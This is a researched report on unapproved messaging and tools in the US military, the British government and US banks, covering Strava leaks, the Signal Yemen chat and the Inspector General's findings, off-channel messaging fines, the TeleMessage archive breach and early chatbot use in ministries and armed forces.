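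The auditors then found that only three of the five Defense Department policy offices they examined had issued any policy or guidance on the risk, and that it was narrow. The department's main instruction on online information, for example, set no procedures for apps and devices that collect data. Of the ten military services and agencies the auditors examined, nine did not train staff consistently across the relevant areas of security, and eight had not assessed the threat across all of them. Most looked only at operations security, which means hiding clues to what forces are about to do, and neglected matters such as the safety of staff and their families.

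GAO made 12 recommendations, asking the department to review its policies as a whole, make its offices work together on the risk, train staff in all the relevant areas and complete the assessments it already requires. The department agreed with 11 and partly agreed with the other. The ten organisations were not a representative sample. The auditors read documents and interviewed officials, so they learned what staff had been taught but not whether staff turned off their GPS. More training may well help people who don't know the risk, but a French sailor posted his run in wartime even though the navy says it regularly warns its sailors about geolocation.

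### Changing the settings or ordering people to change them

Strava changed its privacy settings after 2018. Bourdon told GIJN that the controls were "actually quite good" and easy to find, but that most of the people he was tracing had not used them. The company still says it expects "people working in sensitive professions" to use them. Like Shanahan's order, the controls protect only people who remember to act. If runs were private by default, a soldier who did nothing would be protected. An RTÉ commentary on the Charles de Gaulle case, published in April 2026, called the problem a "design mismatch" because Strava is built for sharing, which also gives the company little commercial reason to change the default.

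The armed forces can set defaults on the phones they own. By April 2026, Central Command had used a central server to turn off personalised advertising on its government phones, though users could still change a related advertising setting. It was moving the phones to a new server that could turn off location services altogether. These measures do not cover personal phones, which the command also allows. The command acknowledges that turning off geolocation does not always fully disable it on commercial products.

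In May 2026 fourteen members of Congress, in a letter led by Wyden (2026), wrote that the department's existing policies "have not been effective". They asked it to disable the advertising ID, the number that lets advertisers track a phone, on every phone it issues, and to order staff to do the same on personal phones they take to bases or deployments. Disabling the ID on issued phones would work without any effort from staff, but the order on personal phones would have the same weaknesses as the one from 2018. Wyden and Harrigan later asked the Inspector General to review whether the department's policies and technical controls work.

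Private defaults would not have prevented every leak. In 2022 the Israeli group FakeReporter planted fake running segments, stretches of route on which users compare times, inside six secret bases and exposed 100 people. The5krunner writes that this worked even against private accounts. In September 2026 The Brussels Times' *Sensitive data on Belgian military personnel exposed for months* reported that the travel app Polarsteps had made more than 30 service members traceable, because its underlying systems released more than ordinary users could see in the app. Soldiers could not have discovered this by checking what the app displayed, and would have been protected only if they had not installed it or had left their phones at home.

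### The five-date record

The American and French cases need separate columns because the two forces made their rules at different times.

| | US military | French Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool available | 2009, when Strava launched | 2009 |
| First known use inside | By 2017, on the evidence of the heatmap | About 2015, at Île Longue |
| First public harm | 27 January 2018, when Ruser pointed out the bases | January 2025, when Le Monde reported on submarine crews |
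| First specific rule | 3 August 2018, the order on geolocation features | Before January 2025, the limits on devices at Île Longue; exact date unknown |
| First known breach after the rule | By April 2026, workouts at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base | By January 2025, runs at Île Longue, if the limits covered watches; otherwise 13 March 2026, the run in the Charles de Gaulle's group |

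## Signal and WhatsApp in defence and government

Strava users who exposed a base seldom thought they were sending information to anyone, whereas people who discuss work on a messaging app send it deliberately and usually believe they know who will read it. In March 2025 some of the most senior officials in the US government were wrong about who would read their messages.

On 24 March The Atlantic, an American magazine, reported that the president's national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had added its editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Goldberg, to a Signal group discussing air strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The group's 19 members included the vice-president, the secretaries of state and defense and the heads of the intelligence agencies. Signal is a free app with end-to-end encryption, which means that the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the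 recipients' devices can unscramble it.

### What the defense secretary sent

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) investigated Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat. On the evening of 14 March, the general commanding US forces in the Middle East emailed the plan for the next day's strikes over SIPRNet, the military's secret network. He marked the email secret and barred its release to foreigners. At 11:44 the next morning, Washington time, Hegseth used his personal phone to send some of its contents to the Signal group.

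He wrote that the first F-18s would take off at 12:15, 31 minutes after he sent the message, and that their strike window would start at 13:45. He gave the attack drones' launch time and said that the first bombs would "definitely" drop at 14:15. A second wave of F-18 strikes and the first Tomahawk missiles would follow at 15:36. He also copied a phrase from the general's email, "We are currently clean on OPSEC", meaning that the enemy had no warning.

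The general's next email, at 12:55, gave updated times that no longer matched the chat, so the Inspector General concluded that Hegseth had used the first email. Hegseth spent the day in a temporary secure room at his home, where he spoke to the command over classified systems that he could also have used to brief officials outside the Pentagon.

### The rule and the defence

The Pentagon's main rule on messaging is DoD Instruction 8170.01, issued in January 2019. It forbids staff to handle non-public information on messaging services that the department does not control, "regardless of the service's perceived appearance of security". It also forbids them to use personal accounts for convenience. An exception must meet three conditions:

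- there is an emergency or another critical mission need;
- official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable;
- the use serves the interests of the department or the government.

Hegseth could argue that he met the third condition, but it is hard to see how he met the second when there were secure systems in the same room.

He declined an interview but sent the Inspector General a one-page statement in July 2025. He wrote that, as the department's senior classification authority, he could decide what was secret. He said he had picked out "non-specific general details" that were either unclassified or safe to declassify, and had named no targets or locations. He also argued that any observer in the area could have seen the actions he described.

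The Inspector General accepted that Hegseth had this authority, which only the president can overrule. But the rule covers all non-public information, and declassifying a strike time does not clear it for release. Hegseth's message therefore broke the rule whether or not its contents were still classified.

The Inspector General did not decide whether Hegseth had declassified the information. Central Command told investigators in April that, to its knowledge, nobody had asked to declassify it and it remained classified. The department's manual also requires officials to mark information as declassified before treating it as unclassified. However, a secretary with the final say on declassification does not need to request it.

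Hegseth's point about observers is weak. At 11:44 nobody watching the region could have seen a take-off scheduled for 12:15 or a missile launch scheduled for 15:36. The Inspector General warned that if the Houthis had received the message, they might have moved people and equipment or countered the attack. That did not happen, so the documented harm is a serious risk before the strikes and a public disclosure after them.

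*Inside the Pentagon IG's Findings on Signalgate*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, recounts that Hegseth called the Inspector General's findings "Total exoneration" and argues that they were the opposite. The article's view is closer to the truth, since the Inspector General found both a breach and a danger to pilots, but he did not find that Hegseth had leaked classified information.

### The missing messages

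Under US law, an official who does government business on a private account must send a complete copy to an official account within 20 days. The Signal group deleted messages automatically after a week. Waltz extended the limit to four weeks on 16 March, but the change applied only to new messages. Hegseth's strike message would have disappeared from his phone around 22 March, two days before The Atlantic published its first article.

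On 27 March, staff took screenshots of the messages that remained on his phone. The screenshots start on 16 March and omit the strike plan. They show that on 26 March the participant listed as Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had cut the time before messages were deleted to eight hours.

Hegseth's office refused to give investigators his phone. The Pentagon also declined to hand over a fuller version of the chat that White House lawyers had compiled, because the Pentagon had not created it. The Inspector General had to rely on The Atlantic's transcript, the best public record of the discussion, which came from a participant who had been included by mistake.

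A Pentagon lawyer replied that 27 March fell within the 20 days, that someone else had set the timer and that Hegseth had been busy travelling. The Inspector General did not accept this because the lawyer supplied no supporting documents. The law also requires a complete copy, and by 27 March Hegseth could no longer make one. Anyone who joins a group with a one-week timer has only seven days to save the messages, even though the law allows 20. Software that archives messages automatically would solve this, though hackers breached one such product, TeleMessage, in 2025.

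### Other groups on the same phone

Eight officials told the Inspector General that Hegseth had used Signal on his own phone for other official business. One described a group called "Defense Team Huddle" that included people from outside the department, among them Hegseth's wife, according to The Cipher Brief. An official said he had posted the Yemen strike details there too, but investigators did not have the phone and could not check.

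Much of the other use was mundane. Hegseth and others arranged meetings, discussed replies to the press and told staff to look at their official email. Hegseth had asked his communications team for a way to use his personal phone from his Pentagon office, where phones are forbidden. In February 2025 the team ran a cable from a keyboard, mouse and screen on his desk to the phone, which stayed outside. Hegseth said this was for private messages, and the team said it met security requirements. Officials removed it by late April, before the Inspector General could test whether it did. Many employees would want to use their private messages at work in this way, though few could have had such a system built.

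### Seven earlier reports

The Inspector General made no recommendation about Hegseth's use of Signal because he regarded it as one instance of a department-wide problem. A companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), provides the evidence by reviewing seven earlier reports. They contained 48 recommendations, 22 of which were still open on 24 September 2025.

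| Report published | Subject | Recommendations | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Working from home in the pandemic | 3 | 0 |
| June 2021 | Director of the Defense Digital Service | 1 | 0 |
| March 2022 | Communicating with foreign partners in the pandemic | 13 | 3 |
| February 2023 | Apps on department phones | 16 | 9 |
| November 2023 | Group supporting Ukraine | 7 | 6 |
| July 2024 | Air Force logistics team in Romania | 3 | 0 |
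| October 2024 | Follow-up on the group supporting Ukraine | 5 | 4 |

A recommendation can stay open after an office has acted on it. The chief information officer's staff said they had finished the work on phone apps and were waiting for a legal review. A closed recommendation shows that an office took the agreed step, which may not have changed what people do. All three 2021 recommendations on working from home are closed, but they concerned planning and network tests, so their closure doesn't show whether staff stopped using outside video services.

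The clearest early breach was at the Defense Digital Service, a small unit of technologists who work on the Pentagon's software problems and so understood the risks better than most. The Inspector General upheld complaints that between March and June 2020 its director regularly used an unauthorised messaging and calling app for official matters and condoned its use by his staff. Five of his 11 subordinates said they had the impression that people discussed classified or sensitive matters on the app. Four had the impression that people used it to avoid records rules and freedom-of-information requests.

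The report on phone apps found that the department had made such use easy. Some components gave staff unrestricted access to public app stores on their government phones, and some offered risky messaging apps in their own official stores. A soldier who found an app in an official store could reasonably have thought it was approved.

### Romania, Wiesbaden and Kyiv

Two cases from the Ukraine war are useful to compare because they involve the same kind of work. In Romania, a US Air Force team tracked and coordinated shipments of military equipment to Ukraine. Its members sent official information over public networks, using personal devices and outside messaging apps, and mishandled classified and sensitive data. The Inspector General blamed their command for failing to give them guidance on which details of the mission were classified, or the equipment to do the job on approved systems.

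A ban could not have fixed the second problem, because the team still needed a way to coordinate shipments. The Inspector General recommended clear guidance, suitable equipment and training that drew on the team's mistakes, and has since closed all three recommendations. No published follow-up shows whether the team stopped using the apps.

The Army-led group in Wiesbaden, Germany, coordinates American military support for Ukraine. In November 2023 the Inspector General reported problems with how its staff communicated about arms shipments. When his team returned, it found that practice had improved. A subordinate command post had written procedures that told staff to use approved systems suited to the classification of what they were sending and to keep non-public information off outside apps. This is one of the few before-and-after findings on messaging in any armed force.

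The evidence is thin, though. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Management Advisory* (2024) is classified, so the improvement is known only from a short summary without figures. The staff also knew that inspectors had criticised them, which may have made them more careful regardless of the procedures. The Inspector General still wanted regular reminders, penalties for repeated violations and inspections that covered public messaging apps. If the group's own inspections did not yet cover the apps properly, some use probably went unnoticed.

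Better procedures did not make the whole group careful either. The Washington Examiner's *Army general involved in Ukraine support improperly handled classified intelligence, watchdog concludes* (2026) reported that the group's commander had failed to protect classified material on a trip to Kyiv in spring 2024, between the two inspections, though that case did not involve messaging.

In April 2024 the American embassy in Kyiv took the weaker step of sending staff a notice reminding them of their duty to keep records, and did nothing more to make sure that they did. The State Department Office of Inspector General (2025) found that many staff reported using Signal for official business without consistently saving the messages. The comparison with Wiesbaden is loose, because Wiesbaden's procedures concerned which system to use rather than record-keeping, but it fits the idea that written rules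 work better when they tell people which tool to use for which information.

### Nobody has counted

The Inspector General asked the under secretary for intelligence and security to find out how many staff used outside apps for official business. The under secretary's office declined, though it agreed that such use was probably widespread. Its officials said they had no authority to search phones across the department, and that searching private phones would require consent or legal process. Finding Signal on a government phone would prove little, because staff may install such apps for personal use. The officials did not expect anyone to approve a survey, or the answers to be useful.

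Instead, they offered to add two questions to a form planned for 2027. Each component would say whether its leaders knew if their staff used such apps for work, and whether the leaders had done anything about it. The form would include an instruction to leaders not to ask their staff.

The objection to surveying staff is much weaker than the objections to searching their phones, which are sound. The Inspector General's survey of working from home produced a usable, if imprecise, estimate. Survey researchers also have methods for questions that people are afraid to answer. In one, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands tails, and answers truthfully if it lands heads. No individual "yes" is an admission, but the rate can still be estimated from the total. If a share *p* of staff break the rule, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/2 + *p*/2, so 60% answering "yes"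 would imply that about 20% break it. Some people would still lie, but the estimate would be better than none.

The Inspector General rejected the offer as too slow and too limited, and his tracking page lists the recommendation as open. The seven reports show that the practice recurs in very different parts of the department, but until somebody does the work, it will be unclear whether 5% or 50% of staff take part and whether the practice is growing.

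To support their position, the officials cited an earlier exercise in which 96% of the components that replied said their leaders and staff knew the risks of outside websites and apps and had received training on them. The officials concluded that the problem was compliance. The figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because offices were answering for their own staff. If it is roughly right, more general training will do little good, but the Inspector General recommended it. His proposal to train senior leaders separately has better support. The officials cited a 2022 study of unauthorised disclosures which found that some managers believe they "outrank" the need for training.

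### A decade of reminders

A Pentagon instruction of September 2012 already barred staff from using personal accounts for official communication unless official channels were unavailable. From 2015 onwards the department issued at least ten more policies and memos touching on outside messaging. In January 2018 Patrick Shanahan, who signed the order on fitness trackers later that year, told all staff that intentional violations could lead to discipline. In a memo of March 2020 the department told people working from home not to share its information on outside messaging apps. The period covered by the Defense Digital Service complaints began three days later.

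The exceptions were less clear than the prohibition. A 2016 memo suggested that staff might use a private account where an official one would seriously delay administrative messages or keep staff from working efficiently, which almost any busy person could claim. The 2019 instruction ruled out convenience as a reason and let heads of components approve outside services, but did not explain how. In October 2023 the chief information officer required final approval from the department's chief information security officer. The revised instruction of 12 March 2025, published three days before the Yemen strikes, left this requirement out. The chief information officer's office has since admitted that there is confusion over who can grant a waiver, and promised to make the policies consistent.

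### Why staff prefer the apps

Speed is the obvious attraction. Hegseth gave a version of this reason when he said he wanted to give the other officials advance notice because they would soon be calling partner governments and speaking to the press. People carry their phones everywhere and their colleagues already have the app, whereas a classified terminal is fixed in one room.

Communicating with foreign partners is harder, because an American officer cannot require a foreign one to install a Pentagon system. The Inspector General found in 2022 that the department's tools did not meet all the needs of its regional commands, and that some partners lacked the equipment or skills to use them. The chief information officer's office admitted in September 2025 that the department's systems still did not fully meet commanders' need to exchange unclassified messages with allies. Staff may therefore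 have no practical choice but to use an outside app or an ordinary phone call.

There is a good case for the app in that choice. Nextgov's *Several Pentagon commands failed to keep good track of classified mobile devices* (2024) reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, had penetrated American phone companies and wiretap systems, and that investigators believed it was still inside. A phone company can access ordinary calls and texts as they cross its network, so an intruder there may be able to as well. If the calls and texts are end-to-end encrypted, the intruder sees only scrambled data. In December 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised senior officials and others at high risk to use encrypted apps such as Signal.

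The encryption protects a message only in transit, so anyone who controls a phone at either end can read it, as can anyone in the group. In February 2025 Google's security researchers reported that Russian hackers were tricking Signal users into linking their accounts to a device the hackers controlled, which then received every new message. If an owner connected a personal agent to the app, the agent would also read messages after decryption.

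The Yemen plans were exposed without anyone breaking Signal's encryption, because Waltz had added a journalist to the chat by mistake. He could not have done so on a system that admitted only officials with security clearances. Signal was probably safer than an open phone line for the team in Romania, which had no approved equipment, but much less safe than the classified systems in Hegseth's house. Rules that don't consider the available alternatives treat these two cases the same.

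The Inspector General's first recommendation was therefore to provide a better official alternative. It should work on the phones of people inside and outside the department, support group chats, handle classified and unclassified material, save records and be easy to use. These requirements are demanding, especially since the department allows classified messages on only a few special devices issued to senior leaders. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog wants defense CIO to supply evidence of improvements in ‘Signalgate’ aftermath* reported in December 2025 that the Pentagon had been working on secure messaging since March but had published few details.

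### WhatsApp in the British government

Britain regulated the same habit, and the main worry there was lost records. In July 2022 the Information Commissioner, who enforces the UK's data-protection and freedom-of-information laws, published an investigation into the health department's use of private messaging and email during the pandemic. He found that ministers and officials had used these channels extensively and that the department lacked proper controls. The practice predated the pandemic and was common elsewhere in government. He reprimanded the department and called for a wider review, but he accepted that quick messages were useful and did not say that using WhatsApp was itself illegal.

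Matt Hancock, the former health secretary, gave more than 100,000 of his WhatsApp messages to Isabel Oakeshott, a journalist who was helping him write a book. She passed them to The Daily Telegraph, which began publishing them at the end of February 2023. As with the Yemen chat, encryption could not prevent the leak because someone with legitimate access to the messages shared them.

The Cabinet Office issued new guidance a month later, on 30 March 2023. It allows ministers and officials to use private channels with care, forbids them for secret and top-secret material, and requires staff to copy significant government information into official systems. It permits disappearing messages, provided they don't interfere with record-keeping. Each person must therefore judge which messages are significant, though an informal exchange that looks trivial at the time may be important to an inquiry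 two years later.

Boris Johnson, the former prime minister, could not supply the public inquiry into the pandemic with about 5,000 messages from the first half of 2020, and said he had not deleted them. Nicola Sturgeon, the former first minister of Scotland, told the inquiry in January 2024 that she had not kept her informal messages, but said that official records covered the decisions. Both losses predate the 2023 guidance, so they show why a rule was needed but don't show whether it works.

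The Scottish government then chose a stricter approach, announcing in December 2024 that staff would stop using WhatsApp and similar apps on official phones by spring 2025. The ban removes the need to judge each message, and an IT department can enforce it by blocking the apps. It does not cover personal phones, like the one Hegseth used to send his message.

### The five-date record

The Pentagon's rules came years before the first prominent leak, whereas the UK's specific guidance followed one by a month.

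| | US Defense Department | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| Tool available | 2009 for WhatsApp; 2014 for Signal | 2009 for WhatsApp |
| First known use inside | March to June 2020, the Defense Digital Service; earlier use is very likely | Before the pandemic, according to the Information Commissioner; exact date unknown |
| First public harm | 24 March 2025, The Atlantic's article on the Yemen chat | February 2023, the leak of Hancock's messages |
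| First specific rule | September 2012, the limit on personal accounts; January 2019, the instruction that Hegseth broke | 30 March 2023, the Cabinet Office guidance; rules on private email date from 2013 |
| First known breach after the rule | March to June 2020, the Defense Digital Service | Unclear, because the guidance permits much of the use |

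## Fines for private messaging at banks, and a hacked archiving app

For more than a decade the Pentagon responded to private messaging mainly with reminders. US financial regulators found the same habit among bankers and traders, and from December 2021 they imposed about $3.5 billion in fines. Some banks and government offices also bought modified messaging apps that copy every message into an archive. In May 2025 a hacker broke into one of these archives.

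### Why a banker's text message is a record

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires brokers to make and keep whatever records the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prescribes. The Fifth Circuit's *Apex Clearing Corporation versus Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) explains that the SEC's Rule 17a-4 sets how long brokers must preserve them, and that the duty extends to business messages on employees' own phones. Personal messages usually don't count as records. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, has similar rules.

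Investigators need these records to work out who knew what before a suspicious trade. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, cited the foreign exchange scandal of 2013, in which traders broke the law over unofficial channels. The regulators were therefore mainly concerned about lost evidence, as in the British government's case, and a firm could break the rule without leaking anything. The industry calls messages on unofficial channels "off-channel communications".

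### How the cases were built

The first case grew out of a CFTC investigation into some of JPMorgan's trading, for which the agency had subpoenaed messages. A third party then gave the CFTC texts and WhatsApp messages from JPMorgan traders, including some that the subpoenas covered. According to CFTC (2021), when its staff raised this, the bank replied that it already knew such messaging was widespread and longstanding. Employees had been sending these messages since at least July 2015, against the bank's own policy, and so had some of the supervisors responsible for that policy.

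According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the bank had often answered SEC subpoenas without searching employees' personal devices, so investigators received some evidence late and some never. On 17 December 2021 JPMorgan admitted the facts and agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC. The SEC said it was investigating other firms and invited them to report themselves.

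The SEC then ran an enforcement sweep, charging groups of firms with the same violation at the same time. Firms settled on largely standard terms, which one of them, Apex Clearing, called "take-it-or-leave-it". At US Bank and the broker Oppenheimer, CFTC staff sampled employees' personal devices and found that everyone in the sample had broken the firm's policy, according to Global Relay's *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms*. The share across each firm may be lower, because investigators may have picked people whose jobs involved a lot of messaging.

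The largest group of settlements came in September 2022. ThinkAdvisor's *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations* (2022) reported $1.1 billion in SEC fines and $710 million in CFTC fines. In her *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable* (2022), the CFTC commissioner said that staff had used the apps to avoid creating records. Some surely did, but the regulators didn't have to prove motive, and a banker whose client writes on WhatsApp has an innocent reason to reply there.

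The SEC's total comes from its own release, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and the CFTC's total comes from CFTC (2024).

| | SEC | CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, December 2021 | $125 million | $75 million |
| September 2022 | $1.1 billion from 16 firms | $710 million from 11 institutions |
| Total from December 2021 | $2.3 billion in 95 actions, to January 2025 | Over $1.23 billion from 28 institutions, to December 2024 |

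One action can cover several firms, which is why the SEC counted more than 100 firms by late 2024, according to BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*. The fines in the two columns can be added together, but the numbers of firms can't, because many banks paid both regulators. Compliance Week put the combined fines at nearly $3.6 billion.

These were the largest penalties yet for record-keeping violations, but they were small for the biggest banks. JPMorgan earned about $48 billion in 2021, so its $200 million in penalties equaled about a day and a half of profit.

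### What firms had to do besides pay

JPMorgan had to hire a compliance consultant to review how it kept messages from personal devices and how it dealt with employees who broke the rules. Other firms accepted similar conditions, including a two-year process with a consultant and a requirement to report employee discipline, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Working to Modify Firms' SEC Texting Settlements* (2025).

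Brokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Under FINRA's rules, an SEC order to carry out conditions like these immediately disqualifies a broker from membership. The broker must then apply to stay in the industry and, if FINRA approves, pay for closer supervision.

The regulators fined firms and rarely pursued individual employees for messaging alone. In an early case against an individual, the CFTC sued a trader named Gorman in February 2021, ten months before the JPMorgan settlement, alleging that he had misled its staff about deleting messages from his personal device after they had told him to preserve them.

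### Whether bankers stopped

Private messaging continued at some firms after the JPMorgan case, although every bank's compliance department knew about the case and a strong deterrent should have reduced the practice from early 2022. US Bank and Oppenheimer were still breaking the rules when the CFTC fined them in March 2024, and CFTC (2024) found that some supervisors there were among the offenders. Another bank reported itself to the CFTC after an internal audit, and the resulting order of August 2024 covered conduct from December 2019 "to the present", according to Orrick's *CFTC fines bank $3M for recordkeeping failures and more* (2024).

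These cases can't show how common it was for staff to continue, because a firm whose staff had stopped in 2022 would be much less likely to appear among them. They also don't show whether staff who continued sent fewer messages than before, and nobody has published a count of private business messages at any bank before and after its fine. The consultants who reviewed firms' controls are best placed to know, but the regulators have not published a summary of the consultants' findings.

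Self-reports are somewhat more encouraging. A-Team Insight reported that three of the 26 firms in the SEC's August 2024 group had come forward before the SEC contacted them and received much smaller penalties. The prospect of a fine evidently made some compliance departments check employees' phones. But three firms is not many, given that the SEC had been asking for self-reports for more than two and a half years.

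BNY paid the SEC $40 million in August 2024 and the CFTC $500,000 in September 2025, both for off-channel messaging, according to Banking Dive. The second penalty does not prove that BNY broke the rules again after the first, because two regulators can punish the same period of conduct separately, as they did with JPMorgan.

The closest thing to a survey of banks' responses is *Clients versus compliance* (Maurin, 2023), an article in the trade publication Risk.net. It reported that most banks had chosen an outright ban, while some were looking for software to monitor private messages. JPMorgan already had a ban during the years covered by its fine. A ban backed by phone checks and discipline may work better than one that supervisors ignore, but the bans alone do not show that bankers changed their behaviour.

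### The regulators change course

The SEC softened its terms before the change of administration in January 2025. On 13 January it announced settlements with 12 firms for about $63 million, without imposing the conditions that had triggered FINRA's closer supervision. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* (2025) predicted that these might be the last such settlements, and so far they have been.

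Firms that had settled earlier asked for the same terms. Robert Cook and Greg Ruppert, two FINRA executives, wrote in *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements* (2025) that the new terms were significantly less burdensome. In April 2025 the SEC voted two to one to refuse, reasoning that "settlor's remorse" was no reason to reopen a settlement. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because the SEC had not explained why it treated similar firms differently. Apex went to court, and in August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against it, holding that a better deal for other firms was not the kind of changed circumstance that justified rewriting the order against Apex.

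The CFTC cut its fines in 2025. In March its acting chair, Caroline Pham, offered to settle compliance cases quickly if they involved no fraud, customer harm or market abuse. That September, BNY, Santander and SMBC each paid $500,000, whereas the largest banks had earlier paid the CFTC $75 million or more.

In April 2026 the SEC went further and repudiated its own campaign. It said the 95 actions had "identified no direct investor harm", brought investors no benefit and misallocated the agency's resources. The new leadership is right that the fines did not compensate anyone for a loss. But its claim about harm is weaker, because investigators would have looked for evidence of harm in the missing messages. JPMorgan had admitted that its failures permanently deprived investigators of some evidence.

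The duty to keep records has not changed, but the penalties for ignoring it have fallen. For the year to September 2026, SEC (2026) reported $343 million in civil penalties for violations of every kind, less than a third of what it had imposed for messaging in one month of 2022. The agency says it now prioritizes fraud, market manipulation, insider trading and similar misconduct. If fines kept bankers off WhatsApp, use should now be rising, but nobody appears to be measuring it.

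### An app that kept the records

Archiving software can keep records without requiring staff to give up the apps their contacts use. TeleMessage, an Israeli company, made modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat that saved a copy of each message in an archive. Such an app could have preserved the Yemen strike messages that were no longer on Hegseth's phone.

The public learned by accident that the White House used one. At a cabinet meeting on 30 April 2025, a Reuters photographer captured the phone screen of Michael Waltz, who had set up the Yemen chat. It showed TM SGNL, TeleMessage's version of Signal, and conversations with people listed as the vice-president, the secretary of state and the director of national intelligence. The picture doesn't show whether they also used the modified app, or whether Waltz had it at the time of the Yemen chat. But the app archived the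 messages he received, so it could copy theirs even if they were using ordinary Signal.

Suppose a customs officer used TM SGNL to write to a colleague. The message would travel as follows:

1. The officer's phone encrypts the message and sends it through Signal's servers, which cannot read it.
2. The colleague's phone decrypts it, as with ordinary Signal.
3. The officer's app, which has the readable text because it must display it, sends a second copy to TeleMessage's archive server. Encryption protects this copy on the way, but the server can read it on arrival.
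4. The server forwards the copy to the archive that the officer's employer has chosen, such as a mailbox or a records system.

TeleMessage had advertised end-to-end encryption all the way to the customer's archive. Micah Lee, a journalist and security researcher, analysed the Android app's source code and concluded in *Despite misleading marketing* (2025) that the company could read its customers' messages. His later talk, *We are currently clean on OPSEC* (2025), includes a chapter titled "End-to-Middle-to-End Encryption".

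### The breach of May 2025

On 4 May, four days after the photograph, 404 Media's *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* (2025) reported that a hacker had taken customer data from TeleMessage, including the contents of some messages. The hacker had not obtained Waltz's conversations with cabinet members. *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked* (Lee, 2025) recounts that the break-in took about 20 minutes. TeleMessage had left a diagnostic function on the archive server open to anyone on the internet. The function returned a heap dump, a copy of the server's memory at that moment, which included readable chats, so the hacker did not have to break Signal's encryption or access anyone's phone.

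NBC News then reported a separate breach, and TeleMessage suspended its service, according to Pixel Envy's *Despite Misleading Marketing, TeleMessage Can Access Plaintext Chat Logs*. On 19 May the transparency group Distributed Denial of Secrets released 410 gigabytes of the memory copies. Lee (2025) explains in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* that the group restricted access because the files were full of personal information. He found hundreds of customers in the files, including the Washington police, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and JPMorgan, the first bank the regulators had fined. Being named in the files does not show that a customer's messages leaked.

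Reuters identified more than 60 government users in the data, including customs officials, disaster responders, diplomatic staff, Secret Service members and at least one person at the White House. Customs and Border Protection confirmed that it had used TeleMessage and said it had switched the service off.

The approved app thus had a weakness that the consumer app lacked. A thief has to get into one of the phones in a conversation to read ordinary Signal messages, but could also steal TM SGNL messages from a server that handled them for hundreds of organisations. An official who used ordinary Signal with disappearing messages might have broken records law, but this hacker could not have read the messages unless someone else in the chat was using TeleMessage.

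The app could have avoided this weakness by encrypting the second copy with a key that only the customer held, so that TeleMessage's server passed on text it could not decrypt. The customer's own archive would still have been a target, as any official email system is. An approved AI agent that sends text to a company's model can't easily use the same protection, because the model normally needs unencrypted text.

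### The five-date record

The record covers private messaging at US banks and brokers.

| | US banks and brokers |
|---|---|
| Tool available | 2009 for WhatsApp; text messaging much earlier |
| First known use inside | July 2015, at JPMorgan; earlier use is likely |
| First public harm | February 2021, the CFTC's complaint that Gorman had deleted messages; December 2021, JPMorgan's admission that investigators had lost evidence |
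| First specific rule | JPMorgan's ban on unapproved channels; exact date unknown. The general duty to keep records dates from the 1930s |
| First known breach after the rule | July 2015, at JPMorgan, if its ban was already in force |

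## Chatbots in ministries and armed forces

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It let office staff paste a report into a website and get back a summary, translation or draft reply. An employee can start using a chatbot alone, whereas a messaging app is useful only to people whose contacts also have it. Using a chatbot therefore doesn't have to create a group chat that a journalist or regulator could later find.

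The company that runs the chatbot keeps the text on its own servers and, under some settings, trains later models on it. An employer that discovers the upload can't take it back. The weakness is similar to TeleMessage's, because one server holds readable text from many organisations.

### The leak at Samsung

Samsung's chip division began allowing ChatGPT in March 2023 and warned staff not to enter confidential information. Within about three weeks it had found three leaks. One engineer pasted in faulty source code and asked for a fix, and another asked ChatGPT to improve code that identified defective equipment. A third employee transcribed a recorded meeting and asked for minutes.

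The division first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, roughly 170 English words. In early May, Samsung banned generative AI on its own devices and networks because it could not retrieve or delete data held on outside servers. It also told staff not to enter company information into chatbots on their personal devices, though it had little means of enforcing the rule. Nobody has shown that a competitor obtained the code, so the documented harm is that Samsung lost control of it.

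Canale and Soulis cite the episode as a danger of shadow AI, but the engineers were using a tool that their division had permitted. They broke the rule about what to put into it within a month of being warned, even though they knew well how valuable source code was.

### Official tools at the Pentagon

American forces made rules about chatbots before they had their own to offer. In September 2023 the Space Force paused the use of web-based generative AI, citing data security. The founder of Ask Sage, one such service, said about 500 people in the Space Force had been using it. He was defending his product, but the pause itself shows that staff had started using such tools. The same month, the Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial models for operational work.

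Nine months later, in June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory launched an official alternative for Air Force and Space Force staff, an experimental chatbot called NIPRGPT that ran on the military's unclassified network. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over security concerns and steered soldiers to its own tools.

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its first department-wide chatbot site, in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. Federal News Network's *Defense Dept opens use of three major AI tools for employees* reported that the department had added OpenAI's ChatGPT for unclassified administrative and policy work and xAI's Grok for tasks such as market research.

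| Date | Official tool | Months after ChatGPT's release | Reported users |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | NIPRGPT | 18 | Tens of thousands within months |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil, with Gemini | 36 | About 1.1 million by early February 2026 |
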